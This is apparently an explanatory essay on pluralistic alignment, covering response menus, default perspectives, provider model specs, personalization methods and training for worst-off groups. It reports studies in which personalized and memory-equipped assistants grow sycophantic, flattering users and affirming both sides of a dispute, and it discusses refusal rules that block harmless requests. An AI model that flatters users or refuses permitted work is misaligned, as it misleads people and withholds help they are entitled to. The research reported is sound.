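They compare a menu of $k$ responses with a single response from a rival assistant. The menu wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's. A system is $(k, f(k))$-robustly aligned if, for every prompt and every rival, its menu wins at least a share $f(k)$ of the time. It achieves asymptotic universal alignment if $f(k)$ approaches 1 as the menu grows. The best possible guarantee is

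$$f(k) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Responses on the menu | Guaranteed win rate | Largest share who could prefer the rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player submits one response, and the player whose response a random user likes best wins. If everyone uses the same policy, no player can win more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another policy. So if $k$ of the players supply the menu and a rival takes the last place, the rival wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and the menu wins at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time.

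No method can guarantee more in general, because if all responses are equally good and users pick one at random, they pick the rival with probability $1/(k+1)$, whichever responses are on the menu.

Developers can build a menu by sampling $k$ times from one ordinary policy, as long as its answers vary enough, so they don't need a special model that writes whole menus. Methods that converge on a single response don't meet this condition. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, Nash learning always gives A. A menu that repeats A five times still has a win rate of 51%, the same as a single answer, because the other 49% of users prefer a rival that offers B.

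RLHF can produce nearly the same failure. The earlier assistant answered A 98% of the time, so five samples from it would all be A about 90% of the time. Real assistants have a similar problem with open-ended tasks. In the *Spectrum Tuning* experiments, the assistant version of Gemma produced about six distinct valid answers in 100 attempts at a task, compared with about 40 for the Spectrum-Tuned version.

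Menus have costs of their own. To guarantee that no missing answer appeals to 10% of users more than everything on offer, a developer needs ten responses, which is a lot to read. A policy designed for long menus may also serve hurried users badly. If a developer designs it for $k$ responses and a user reads only $\ell$ of them, the guarantee falls to

$$\frac{\min(k, \ell)}{k+1}$$

Someone who reads only the first answer in a five-response design is guaranteed 17%, compared with 50% under Nash learning. Cai and Zheng also have no general proof that training will reach the equilibrium for menus of two or more responses.

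A menu suits the necklace prompt, since a user can glance at a short answer and a long one and choose either. It doesn't help with the game prompt, because a menu that offers a refusal alongside the ideas still gives the user the ideas.

### When users don't state a perspective

None of the three example prompts names a perspective, so someone who sends one of them gets the default set by the provider or by a business that builds on the provider's model. This default matters more when fewer people choose a perspective themselves.

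Suppose users split 60/40, anyone who states a perspective gets an answer worth 1, and everyone else gets the default. A default that takes the majority's side is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while a balanced default is worth about 0.78 to each side, the estimate from the survey by Stray and colleagues. The table shows the average value when both sides are equally likely to state a perspective.

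| Users who state a perspective | Majority default | Balanced default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The default perspective would hardly matter if nine in ten users chose their own, but if only one in ten did, the default would affect the average far more than those users' choices.

Someone other than the user may choose the perspective. As Bućan and colleagues point out, it is usually set in the system prompt, a set of instructions that a business can write and its users may never see. A campaign group could deploy an assistant that opposes car-free streets and not tell anyone. Software can also infer a perspective from a user's history.

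Someone must also decide which perspectives to allow. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues support steering models towards many attributes within an acceptable range, and mention that developers may want to exclude hate speech. They accept that setting that range is as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable.

The same behaviour can count as a success or a failure, depending on where one draws the line between steering and manipulation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures how much models' responses shift between a prompt favouring government power and one favouring individual rights. Gemma 3 27B shifted a lot in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages. The paper treats a large shift as susceptibility to manipulation, but a test of steerable pluralism might count it as a good result.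 Resistance that varies by language is hard to defend on either view, because it gives speakers of different languages different options.

### What providers prescribe

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, ranks the company's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override within limits the company sets. By default, the model should be objective on contested questions while remaining willing to explore other perspectives.

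Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the spec's rules by level. Taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on an opinion spectrum are user-level rules, so a user can change them. It separately lists the rules against targeted political manipulation, violent extremist agendas and hateful content about protected groups. Under this scheme, an assistant would answer the streets prompt neutrally but write a one-sided letter to the council if a user asked for one.

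The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) keeps the division between fixed rules and adjustable defaults, and acknowledges that the defaults won't work for everyone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for steering because a request for a perspective can include a false claim, for example that car-free streets always ruin local shops.

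OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wrote the Model Spec partly because it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the defaults lets people criticize them, but OpenAI still decides what users get when they don't state a preference.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* lists three sources of instructions: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and end users. The constitution gives heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic can add guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice, and it wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness. The guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

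Written rules show what a company intends, but Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to them, so both companies also run tests. Bućan and colleagues describe an OpenAI framework with five measures, including political refusals, asymmetric coverage and emotional escalation. Anthropic's even-handedness test compares responses to paired prompts. Even-handedness is different from fidelity, since a model could treat both sides equally by writing weak letters both for and against car-free streets.

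The audit by Bućan and colleagues gives some idea of how much customization the companies' models allow in practice. Only 1.19% of responses were refusals or similar non-answers, even when the prompt explicitly permitted them, and the personas included a hardline authoritarian who sees human nature as dangerous and sinful. But the models only had to choose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreeing with a statement in character is very different from writing a speech for such a person, so the refusal rate could be quite different for longer text.

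## Adapting to each user

An assistant can also personalize its answers by inferring a user's preferences, so nobody has to name a perspective. For the necklace prompt, it might give a short answer because this user has preferred short ones before. For the streets prompt, it might infer from earlier questions about cycling that the user would like to hear the case for expansion. The fragmentation objection applies most directly here, since two people can send the same prompt and get different answers even though neither asked for a particular kind of answer.

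### How a system infers what someone prefers

Methods differ mainly in where they store what they learn about a user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, used a latent variable, a list of numbers that the system infers because it can't observe them. One network converts a few of the user's past comparisons into this variable, $z$. A reward model then takes $z$ as an extra input, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

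$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A, z) - r(B, z)\big)$$

Training adjusts both networks until the predicted choices match the real ones. The numbers in $z$ have no preset meaning, but if users differ mostly in how much detail they like, $z$ will probably come to reflect that. Poddar and colleagues tested this design in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the basic design but gives $z$ less influence when the evidence about a user is weak.

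Another option is a reward model for each user. A separate network per person needs a lot of data from everyone, so developers look for cheaper versions. One of them is LoRe, a baseline in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). It learns a few basis reward functions $r_k$ that all users share, plus a set of weights for each user:

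$$r_u(y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(y)$$

If one reward function favors brevity and another favors detail, a user whose weights on them are 0.8 and 0.2 gets mostly short answers. Developers can also train an adapter for each user. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from a single graphics processor.

Commercial assistants typically use a simpler method, storing facts about the user or a summary of past conversations and adding this text to the prompt (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026).

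### Personalized DPO, step by step

Kirk and colleagues tested a method called personalized DPO on the people whose preferences it had learned. It works as follows:

1. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and rated the responses of several models. Their ratings give pairs of a preferred and a less preferred response, each linked to a user.
2. The system learns a bank of vectors that everyone shares and a set of weights for each user. The weighted sum of the vectors is that user's embedding.
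3. The embedding consists of ten "soft tokens", which enter the model ahead of the prompt as if they were words.
4. Training makes the preferred response more likely, both with the user's own embedding in front and with a generic one.
5. In use, a known user gets their own embedding and a stranger gets the generic one.

For a preferred response $y_1$ and a less preferred response $y_2$, the loss is

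$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma(m_u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_0)$$

$$m_u = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here $m_u$ measures how much more the model, given user $u$'s embedding, favours $y_1$ than the reference policy does, and $m_0$ is the same quantity with the generic embedding. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between individual and common preferences. At $\alpha = 1$ the generic embedding would get no training, so the model would serve new users poorly.

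All users share the same model weights. One person's assistant differs from another's only in its ten soft tokens.

### How accurate a guess has to be

Suppose the system guesses which side of a 60/40 split a user is on and gives the answer that side prefers. Its guess is right with probability $a$ for users on either side.

| Rule | All users suited | A's supporters suited | B's supporters suited |
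|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess, $a = 0.55$ | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Guess, $a = 0.76$ | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Guess, $a = 0.90$ | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Guessing beats the majority's answer on average only if $a$ exceeds 0.6. With a 90/10 split it would have to exceed 0.9.

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody, because minority users get better service while majority users keep what they had. That would be true only if the system never mistook a majority user for a minority one. At 76% accuracy, about 30% of all users gain and 14% lose, which may well be a good trade but is not a Pareto improvement.

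More evidence about each user improves accuracy. If each past choice points to the correct side 70% of the time, independently of the others, one choice gives an accuracy of 70%, three give 78% and five give 84%. If each choice is right only 55% of the time, the system should give the majority's answer, A, unless the choices pointing to B outnumber those pointing to A by at least three.

For the streets prompt, the majority's answer is also too easy to beat. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, a balanced response was worth roughly 0.78 to each side. By that estimate, a system that picks a side would have to guess the user's side correctly more than 78% of the time to do better than the balanced response.

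### What personalization adds in practice

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how often reward models pick the response that suits a particular user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Models with no profile of the user also beat chance, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much personalization adds. Measuring that requires comparing the same system with and without personalization.

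In *PRISM-X*, 530 of the participants returned two years after the original data collection and talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which. They compared the first responses, then held longer conversations, rated them out of 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Version | First response chosen as best | Rating relative to generic model | Price relative to generic model |
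|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| DPO on everyone's pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic Llama model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama with a user profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on the pooled preferences. Tailoring to the individual added about 1.5 points out of 100, and the tailored and pooled versions did not differ significantly in their chances of ranking first after the full conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalize a little, because what people ask about reveals something about them. They also observe that training on people's conflicting preferences could have made the model worse for everyone but did not. This is further evidence against the dilution claim.

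The poor result for profiles in the prompt is weaker evidence. These versions gave shorter answers, which explains much of the penalty, and they used small open models. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a shared term and a personal one, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, and measured how accuracy changed when they set every $\delta_u$ to zero. For 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, it changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When they fitted a personal term for new users from five comparisons, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. They found no reliable benefit from the personal term on the original PRISM data either.

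The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. On artificial data in which users had opposing preferences, using a separate term for each user gave 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for a single shared term. Eldagla and colleagues accept that the method could miss preferences that are weaker or that their reward model represents differently, so the result doesn't show that people in these datasets all want the same thing.

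They also found a bug in the published code for LoRe. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Personalization can help more where people disagree more. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. When simulated users had sharply opposed preferences, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36%. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by five real annotators, nearly all the methods did about equally well. Each annotator agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, which left little to gain from personalization. Gârbacea cites larger benefits, of 15–30%, on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text.

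Average accuracy can also hide weaker results for some users. One simulated user in Dong and colleagues' study agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model captured this user's preferences well, but the method with the best average accuracy, which learns from all users together, captured them only partly.

Many of the encouraging results come from simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three popular benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated user preferences. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. It recovered the overall ranking of the four versions, but after holding its own conversations it chose the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

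### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also measured what they call a personalization tax. They further trained a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning tests, using one user's preferences at a time, and its scores fell by up to 20%. The large losses occurred with simulated users, while training on the human judgments of Reddit summaries changed the scores little. The tests covered reward models rather than finished assistants, so an assistant with separate safety training might lose less.

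*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 assistants on ten tasks with simulated users whose preferences the assistants had to discover by asking. In 29% of cases, the personalized answer suited the user less well than a generic one. Trying to personalize lowered accuracy in mathematics by 3.5% and raised it in social reasoning by 3.1%. The assistants could ask questions over five turns but asked only 1.42 on average, so they often adapted to preferences they had barely investigated.

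Adapting to each user is difficult partly because one person's preferences change with the situation. Li and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants technical terms when she is studying medicine for an exam and plain language when she has a medical emergency. A system that has learned "Alice likes jargon" would use it in the emergency, when she most needs to understand the answer.

### One standard for billions of versions

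Gârbacea responds to the social form of the fragmentation objection. According to this objection, shared behaviour lets people know what to expect from an assistant, and lets outsiders check that it treats users fairly and hold its developer to account. If everyone had a different version, there could be billions of systems, each with its own way of failing. Gârbacea replies that personalization doesn't require giving up shared behaviour, because assistants can adapt style and emphasis while keeping the same commitments to accuracy, safety and ethics for everyone. She calls this bounded personalization, and adds that existing assistants already behave inconsistently across users.

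An auditor could test a sample of personalized assistants instead of every one. With personalized DPO, for example, the auditor could run the same safety test on one model with many users' embeddings. If 1,000 randomly chosen profiles all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of users have a version that would fail. In a service with a billion users, that could still be about three million people, so sampling is a poor way to find rare failures.

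Some methods are also easier to inspect than others. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. They can do this with a written profile, but they can't interpret ten soft tokens. In *PRISM-X* the version with soft tokens did best, so developers may have to give up some performance to let users inspect what a system has learned. Participants rated methods that use explicit choices or stated preferences as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history (53).

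Developers could also limit the number of versions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* recommends a small set of reward functions, partly because extreme personalization might reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarization. It draws on *Personalisation within bounds*, in which Hannah Rose Kirk and others had earlier argued for limits. An auditor could test every policy in a set of six.

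### What the bounds settle

Gârbacea sorts behaviour into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate to personalize | Length, tone, format, level of expertise | Respect the user's preference |
| Requires safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users | Adapt only with transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns |
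| Must remain universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others | Treat everyone the same, whatever they prefer |

The underlying test is who feels the effects. Behaviour that mainly affects the user can vary, and behaviour that affects other people can't.

The necklace prompt belongs in the first class, as does much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Society loses nothing if some users get 50 words about necklaces and others get 350. For these cases, which make up a large part of the problem, bounded personalization is a good answer to the objection.

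It helps much less with the streets prompt, which falls in the second class. Suppose the assistant has inferred that a user supports expansion. It could argue for expansion and disclose why, present both sides, starting with the user's, or give everyone the same neutral answer and adapt only its length. All three could be transparent and leave the user in control. The safeguards set conditions on how an assistant may adapt but don't determine which of these it should do.

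Gârbacea also proposes that systems should satisfy users' preferences as far as possible while still exposing them to diverse views. Someone would then have to decide how much diversity is enough and which views count, as with Overton pluralism. The test of who feels the effects doesn't settle this either, because someone's opinion about car-free streets can affect their neighbours through a vote. She suggests setting the bounds through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree about values. That is a sensible way to choose a rule for political topics, but it means the three classes don't already contain such a rule.

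The line between style and substance is also less clear than it appears in the table. A caveat may be the most important part of an answer about combining two medicines, even though the choice to include caveats, the issue in Gârbacea's 60/40 example, looks like a matter of style. An assistant that has learned to omit caveats would need a separate check to keep that one.

### Flattery and narrower answers

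Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment. In *PRISM-X*, the two versions trained on participants' preferences were about half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, as graded by another model. They also acted more like friends. One of the two was trained on pooled preferences, so the increase seems to come from preference training in general and not from tailoring. With length and other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy.

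Memory can also make models more sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting a stored belief or trait influence an answer that should not depend on it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using artificial conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, by up to 40% compared with models given the conversation itself.

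The systems were sycophantic mainly because they saved short extracts of what users had said and lost the corrections. If someone claims that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, such a system might store only the claim. Bensal and colleagues found three changes that substantially reduced sycophancy without making the systems worse at remembering facts.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine frontier models and found that personal information about the user generally made them more emotionally validating and deferential. Whether it also made them adopt the user's beliefs depended on the context.

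The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from PLURALEVAL, a test by Mundada and colleagues. They collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes, split the comments into single opinions and grouped similar ones. They then asked models to list the opinions people might hold and measured how many of the groups the lists covered. When the prompt revealed the user's own belief, the lists covered fewer groups and left out opposing views, even though the prompt asked for a range of opinions.

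Revealing a belief also made models worse at judging public opinion. In a reply to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. The coverage test uses another model to match opinions, and that model agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 sampled pairs. Reddit's users are also not typical of the public. PLURALEVAL doesn't test memory systems, but a system that adds a user's views to every prompt would also reveal the user's beliefs to the model, without the user doing anything.

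Flattery can also drive two people further apart. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested models on personal disputes narrated once from each side. A sycophantic model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The paper's method, a form of pluralistic training, produced this behavior least often of the methods compared, so keeping plural preferences need not make an assistant more flattering. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between confidence and competence in people reasoning about moral questions. They recommend some friction over unconditional agreement.

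The larger social harms are predictions. Gârbacea warns that personalized assistants could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their present values and erode the common knowledge that public debate needs. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) also mentions that models that mirror their users could create an echo chamber.

The worry has some support, because personalization can reduce how often users read opposing views. If an assistant always gives the majority's answer to the streets prompt, 40% of users read a case they disagree with. That share falls to zero if the assistant instead guesses each user's side correctly and argues for it. Better guesses would therefore make the problem worse, unless the assistant also presents other views. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that accurately predicting one user's preference doesn't show that a system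 represents the disagreement in a population.

Studies of single answers and short conversations can't settle whether people's opinions would move apart. A provider could test this by switching memory off for a random group of users and, several months later, asking everyone to state the best case against their own view.

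## When one binding action must be taken

Personalization is easiest to defend when an answer affects only the person who reads it, but many decisions affect other people or allow only one outcome. For example, an assistant helps with a request or refuses it, a platform removes a post or leaves it up, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) sends an email or doesn't. The fragmentation objection is strongest for these binding actions, because the behaviours that suit the necklace and streets prompts mostly don't work for them.

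Presenting several views doesn't help, because an assistant that explains both sides of the game prompt still has to provide the ideas or withhold them. Adapting to the user doesn't help either, because the people who object are not in the conversation. Nearly everyone who sends the game prompt wants the ideas, so the assistant would nearly always comply. Personalizing a platform has the same problem. It could hide an abusive post from readers who dislike such posts, but everyone else would still see what the post said about its target. Bounded personalization requires one rule for content that harms others, but developers still have to choose that rule.

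An agent that serves several people also needs to know who has the authority to decide. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a single agent whose users have different roles, private information and conflicting interests. Current systems typically merge everyone's instructions into one user's message and have no built-in way to resolve conflicts. If a manager tells an office agent to cancel a booking and a colleague tells it to keep the booking, the agent should check who may decide instead of treating the instructions as two equal votes. A distributional label from strangers is of little use here, though it might help with a task that affects the public.

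### Four rules and three actions

Some yes-or-no choices have a middle option, such as answering the game prompt with general design advice but no details of the coup. The table gives invented values, from 0 to 10, for three groups. As in the original example, 60% of people prefer full help to refusal.

| Action | Keen (60%) | Cautious (25%) | Opposed (15%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
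| Full help | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6.75 | 0 |
| Partial help | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7.10 | 2 |
| Refusal | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4.55 | 3 |

Four plausible rules choose three different actions.

| Rule | What it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The action that most people prefer to each alternative | Full help |
| Average reward | The action with the highest average value | Partial help |
| Worst-off group | The action whose lowest group value is highest | Refusal |
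| Any objection | Refusal, if anyone finds helping unacceptable | Refusal |

Ordinary training on every vote would also rank partial help first if developers compared all the pairs equally often, because partial help has the highest Borda count.

As the Pell Grant example showed, majority rule ignores how much the losers lose. A small group with a lot at stake can win when the action is chosen by average value, but it won't always. In the table above, the opposed group gets an action it values at 2.

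The worst-off and any-objection rules both choose refusal here, but for different reasons. If the keen group valued refusal at 1 instead of 3, perhaps because they had a deadline, the worst-off rule would switch to partial help. The any-objection rule would still refuse, because it counts objections to helping but not to refusing. Its result also depends on how many people the developer asks. If one person in 100 objects to a typical request, a panel of five has a 5% chance of including an objector, while a panel of 100 has a 63% chance. One careless click could block a harmless request. A developer could require objections from, say, 10% of the panel before refusing, but would then have to defend that figure.

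People can also manipulate these rules by misreporting their preferences. If the keen group rated partial help at 7 instead of 8, the averaging rule would choose full help, their favourite. Under the worst-off rule, they could get partial help by claiming that refusal was worth nothing to them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one randomly chosen person. But if the assistant drew a new person for each request, users could repeat the game prompt until they got help.

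### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-off rule into a training method. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and gives each one a reward model.
2. The system assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains the reward models on their groups' votes and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
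3. At each step of training the assistant, the system finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant to raise it.

The resulting policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_u(y)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$ and the last term penalizes drifting from the reference policy. The system discovers the groups by itself, but it has to know which votes came from the same person.

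To show why one reward model isn't enough, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposing preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one majority, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. Assistants were then trained, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the original model's. The win rates are averages over three pairs of groups.

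| Training method | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin seems to help the minority a great deal without hurting the majority, but its reward models learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the minority gains about four points, and even that difference is uncertain because the evaluation used only 50 prompts.

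The tests also didn't include the hardest kind of conflict. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of simulated people wanted a positive tone and 20% wanted brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short, so both groups could get what they wanted. For the game prompt, no action comes close to pleasing everyone, so MaxMin would have to sacrifice some of the majority's value to help the minority.

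### What votes reveal about the worst-off group

MaxMin training has to compare one group's reward with another's, and Shirali and colleagues show that preference votes don't contain enough information for that comparison. Votes depend only on the gap between a group's rewards for two actions, so adding a constant to all of that group's rewards leaves every vote unchanged. But the constant can change which action is best for the worst-off group, as happens here when the opposed group's values all rise by 2.

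| Action | Opposed group, before | Opposed group, after | Lowest value, before | Lowest value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial help | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal | 10 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The worst-off rule now selects partial help instead of refusal, although nobody's preferences have changed. Partial help still has the highest average, because the change adds 0.3 to all three.

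Their Proposition 3.1 generalizes this. Suppose a rule $f$ combines the groups' rewards for a response into one score, and the resulting ranking must be the same for every set of rewards that fits the votes. Then, under mild conditions, $f$ must have the form

$$f(r_1, \dots, r_n) = a + \sum_u w_u r_u$$

or at least rank responses in the same order as such a formula. The proof observes that the difference between two responses' scores must depend only on the groups' reward gaps, since shifting a group's rewards cannot matter. This makes the effects of separate gaps add up, and for any reasonably smooth rule that means a weighted sum.

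The proposition rules out the worst-off rule and the product of everyone's rewards, if the developer has only comparisons. It leaves several other options open:

- **Unequal weights.** A policymaker may still give disadvantaged groups more weight.
- **Rules that use votes.** Majority rule and the Borda count don't need the level of anyone's reward. The Borda count falls outside the proposition because a response's score depends on the responses it competes with.
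- **More informative questions.** The any-objection rule can work if developers ask people directly which actions they find unacceptable. Ratings could also give groups a common zero point, if people use the scale in similar ways.

If developers try to fix the worst-off rule by measuring each group's gain or loss from a fixed baseline, the rule just selects the baseline in the game example. When refusal is the baseline, both kinds of help make the opposed group worse off, so the rule selects refusal. It selects full help when that is the baseline, because either alternative makes the keen group worse off. A better option is to measure each group's regret, which is how much less the group values the chosen action than its favourite. The largest regret is 10 for full help, 8 for partial help and 7 for refusal, so refusal wins narrowly. Adding a constant to a group's values doesn't affect this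 result, but changing the available actions can.

The proposition shows which targets a developer can identify from comparisons, but it doesn't prove that the average is fair. Even the average depends on the assumption that a group that votes more consistently has stronger feelings, but people who hesitate over a decision may have just as much at stake.

### Choosing the jury openly

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, start from almost the same question as the fragmentation objection. If a model predicts that 60% of annotators will call a comment toxic, 30% will not and 10% will be unsure, what should a developer do? They argue that the developer also needs to know who disagrees, and should decide openly whose judgment counts. The method works as follows:

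1. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating of a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly by political affiliation.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's verdict.
4. It combines the verdicts within each jury, then adopts the decision of the median jury.
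5. The developer sees the individual votes and how many of the 100 juries reached the same decision.

The last number shows how much the decision depends on who serves. Suppose jurors vote independently and 60% of the pool would remove a post. About 67% of 12-person juries would have a majority for removal, 18% would tie and 16% would have a majority for keeping it. If 80% of the pool favoured removal, 98% of juries would have a majority for it, so the same decision would depend much less on who serves.

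Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average error in predicting ratings.

| Model | Average error for individuals |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.90 |
| Model that uses the text and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Full jury model | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, so knowing someone's demographic group is a poor substitute for knowing about that person. The jury model also narrowed a gap in error between groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model's was 0.65 and 0.62. For the average verdict of ten people, the classifier's error was 0.41 and the jury model's was 0.27.

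The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators, and their decisions differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, compared with 37.2% on the others. But the comparison changed the prediction model as well as the jury, so some decisions may have changed because the jury model was more accurate. Testing a jury that matched the original pool would have helped to separate the two effects.

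Jury learning answers part of the indeterminacy claim because it produces one decision from divided opinions and lets outsiders see and challenge the choice of jury. Developers can adapt the jury to the topic, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women's issues. They can also search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. But Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could still select racist jurors, or use the jury to avoid responsibility for a decision. The method also needs personal information about annotators, and its simulated jurors don't deliberate.

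Predicting individuals' judgments has since become a standard research task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had one task for predicting the distribution of labels and another for predicting each annotator's label. A jury requires the individual predictions, because a distributional label doesn't identify who voted which way.

### Deciding when a person should review the case

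Vote shares can still determine the right action when mistakes have unequal costs. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, treats the share $p$ of people who call a comment toxic as the chance that it is toxic, and compares three costs:

$$\text{leave} = C_{\text{miss}}\,p, \qquad \text{remove} = C_{\text{wrong}}(1-p), \qquad \text{review} = C_{\text{review}}$$

Suppose leaving up a toxic comment costs 10, removing an acceptable one costs 5 and human review costs 1.5.

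| Share who call it toxic | Leave | Remove | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Leave |
| 40% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | Review |
| 60% | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | Review |
| 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Remove |

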